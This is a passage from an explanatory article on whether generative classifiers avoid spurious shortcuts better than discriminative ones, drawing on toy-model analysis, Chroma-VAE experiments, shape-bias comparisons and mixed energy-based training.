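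But a lasting gradient can't be the whole explanation. The model that predicted the comment and then the label was also trained to make every comment more probable, so its gradient should have lasted too, yet that model did no better than the discriminative one. A lasting gradient seems to help only if the network learns from it how the words depend on the label.

### When the core feature varies

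Li and colleagues made a toy dataset with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, to find out when each method works better. The core feature is centred on $y$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The spurious feature is $By$ in 90% of examples and $-By$ in the rest, and $B$ sets its strength. About a thousand other features contain only noise.

They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, the generative method from the example with the wall. When $\sigma$ was 0.15, the two had similar accuracy on new examples of the same kind, but linear discriminant analysis did much better on the minority whose spurious feature pointed to the wrong class. It gave that feature almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. When they raised $\sigma$ to 0.6, linear discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both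 measures.

We can see why by calculating the weights that linear discriminant analysis would approach with unlimited data. Because the features are independent within each class, each weight is the difference between the class averages divided by the variance:

$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad w_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{1.6B}{0.36B^2} = \frac{4.44}{B}$$

The spurious feature has size $B$, so it contributes 4.44 to the score however strong it is. When $\sigma$ is 0.15, the core feature contributes 88.9 on average, and the classifier gets nearly every minority example right. When $\sigma$ is 0.6, the core feature contributes only 5.6 on average, and the classifier gets 63% of them right, while a classifier that used only the core feature would get 95%.

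The generative method therefore favours features that vary little within a class, whether or not they belong to the object. A cow's shape in a photograph varies a lot with its pose and the camera's position. If the grass varies less, modelling the inputs could make a network rely more on the grass. Li and colleagues also varied the strength of the spurious feature and the amount of noise, and found that neither method was always better. Discriminative classifiers did better when there was little noise, because this made it harder for them to memorise exceptions. Li and colleagues matched their real datasets to regions of this toy model after seeing the results, so we can't use it to predict which method will do better on a new dataset.

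### When modelling the picture isn't enough

Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues had found earlier, in *Chroma-VAE* (2022), that generative training didn't prevent shortcuts. They used variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it from the list. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether a celebrity was blond. They added a small blue patch to 90% of the blond people's pictures and to none of the others.

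| Classifier | Patches on all blond people | No patches | Patches on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 99.8% | 90.9% | 4.5% |
| Generative, one model per class | 93.5% | 61.2% | 4.0% |
| Chroma-VAE | 95.6% | 91.8% | 87.2% |

The generative classifier did as badly as the discriminative one when the patches moved to the other class, and much worse when there were no patches. But its predictions in the last column were reasonable given its training data. Every training picture with a patch showed a blond person, so in a correct model of those pictures, a patch would be overwhelming evidence for "blond". But in Waterbirds, some birds appear on the wrong background, so a generative model can learn that a waterbird on land is unusual but possible.

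A second experiment used coloured handwritten digits. In the training images, colour matched the label 90% of the time, while digit shape could predict it at most 75% of the time. When the colours were reversed, a VAE combined with a classifier got 13.2% right, and an ordinary classifier got 17.8%. Even the best possible predictor for the training data would have relied mostly on colour, so neither experiment shows what a generative classifier does when the core feature is the more reliable one. VAEs are also weaker models of images than diffusion models.

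The method that gave the paper its name instead divides the VAE's compressed list into two parts. The network reconstructs the picture from both parts, but a classifier receives only the first. Training that classifier draws the easiest predictive cue into the first part, and the second part has to hold most of the other information needed for the reconstruction. The method then discards the first classifier and trains a new one on the second part alone.

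This worked when an easy cue and a hard one agreed in every training picture, a case where methods that look for mistakes fail. On pictures that joined a 0 or 1 to an item of clothing, worst-group accuracy rose from 0.6% to 73.8%. Reconstruction kept information about the clothing that the network had little need for if it only had to predict the label. On chest X-rays from two collections with different rates of pneumonia, worst-group accuracy rose from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%.

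The method still depends on the easiest cue being the spurious one, which nobody can confirm from the picture. If the easiest way to recognise a zebra is by its stripes, the method would try to discard the stripes. Yang and colleagues also warn that the method may not suit a shortcut that takes a lot of information to describe, such as a whole background.

### Shape, texture and blur

Some generative classifiers also resemble people more closely in their use of shape. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three image generators into classifiers. For each class, they gave the generator a description such as "a bad photo of a dog" and measured how well it accounted for the picture. They tested the classifiers on the pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that match either the shape or the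 texture, shape bias is the share that match the shape.

| Classifier | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| Imagen (diffusion) | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion (diffusion) | 93% |
| Parti (predicts a picture piece by piece) | 92% |
| ViT-22B (discriminative, 22 billion parameters) | 87% |
| CLIP, one description per class | 80% |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per class | 57% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 21% |

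These models differ in their training data, size and design, as Jaini and colleagues acknowledge. They suspected that noise was part of the explanation, because it hides fine texture before it hides an outline. When they trained and tested a ResNet-50 on pictures with similar noise, without changing its discriminative objective, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. But its accuracy across 17 sets of altered pictures fell from 56% to 43%.

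Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested whether this could explain Imagen's results. They blurred or shrank pictures before giving them to a version of CLIP, which they didn't retrain. CLIP's shape bias rose steadily from 60% as they removed more detail. They conclude that the loss of detail can account for Imagen's shape bias without a generative objective.

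They also measured how consistently each model made mistakes on the same pictures as people, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. CLIP scored 0.28 on the original pictures, 0.35 after they were shrunk to Imagen's resolution and 0.37 with the best amount of blur. Imagen scored 0.31. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and Wolff and colleagues argue that human vision itself filters out much of the fine detail when a picture is shown that briefly.

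This is strong evidence that shape bias doesn't require a generative model, but weaker evidence about the other two generators. Stable Diffusion used 512 by 512 pixel images and Parti used 256 by 256, so shrinking to 64 by 64 can't explain their results. They could ignore fine detail for other reasons, or the generative objective could matter.

### Mixing the two objectives

To isolate the objective, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, used a network that can do both tasks with the same logits. The overall level of the logits doesn't affect an ordinary classifier's answers, but a joint energy-based model uses it to represent how probable the picture is:

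$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{z_k}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the total over all possible pictures and labels, and nobody can calculate it. Training approximates its effect by raising the level for real pictures and lowering it for pictures the model generates. The softmax of the same logits still gives $p(y \mid x)$.

The researchers trained networks with the same design and data, changing only the weight $\alpha$ on modelling the pictures, from $\alpha = 0$ for purely discriminative training to $\alpha = 1$ for only modelling pictures. Shape bias rose with $\alpha$ and came close to 70% in the best mixed networks. When they adjusted the conflicting pictures to make them more probable under the model, shape bias rose further for networks with $\alpha$ of at least 0.3 but hardly changed for the purely discriminative one. Because the networks shared a design, this is better evidence that modelling pictures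 can make a network use shape more than the comparison of image generators is.

Networks given mixed training ($\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.8) best matched human vision in six comparisons. One comparison used maps of the areas people had marked as useful for recognising an object. The purely discriminative network's maps were scattered, while those of the network with $\alpha = 0.3$ concentrated on parts of the object that people had also marked.

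The network at the purely generative end of the scale models $p(x)$ without labels, so it isn't a generative classifier, and its poor results in naming objects are not evidence against a network that models each class. Chang Ortega and colleagues left it out of the test with adjusted pictures for this reason. Adding $p(x)$ helped here but changed nothing in the matched test on CivilComments. In the energy-based network, the same logits have to represent both the class and the probability of the picture, while the language model predicted the words and the label in separate steps. The two studies also measured different things, and a network that uses shape more won't necessarily do better when a bird appears on the wrong background.

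Generative classifiers also need a lot of computation, which Li and colleagues describe as impractically high at present. For each picture in Waterbirds, they used 100 samples of noise with each of the two labels, so their diffusion model ran 200 times where a ResNet runs once. The same procedure with ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 100,000 runs per picture, although testing only the most promising labels thoroughly would reduce this.
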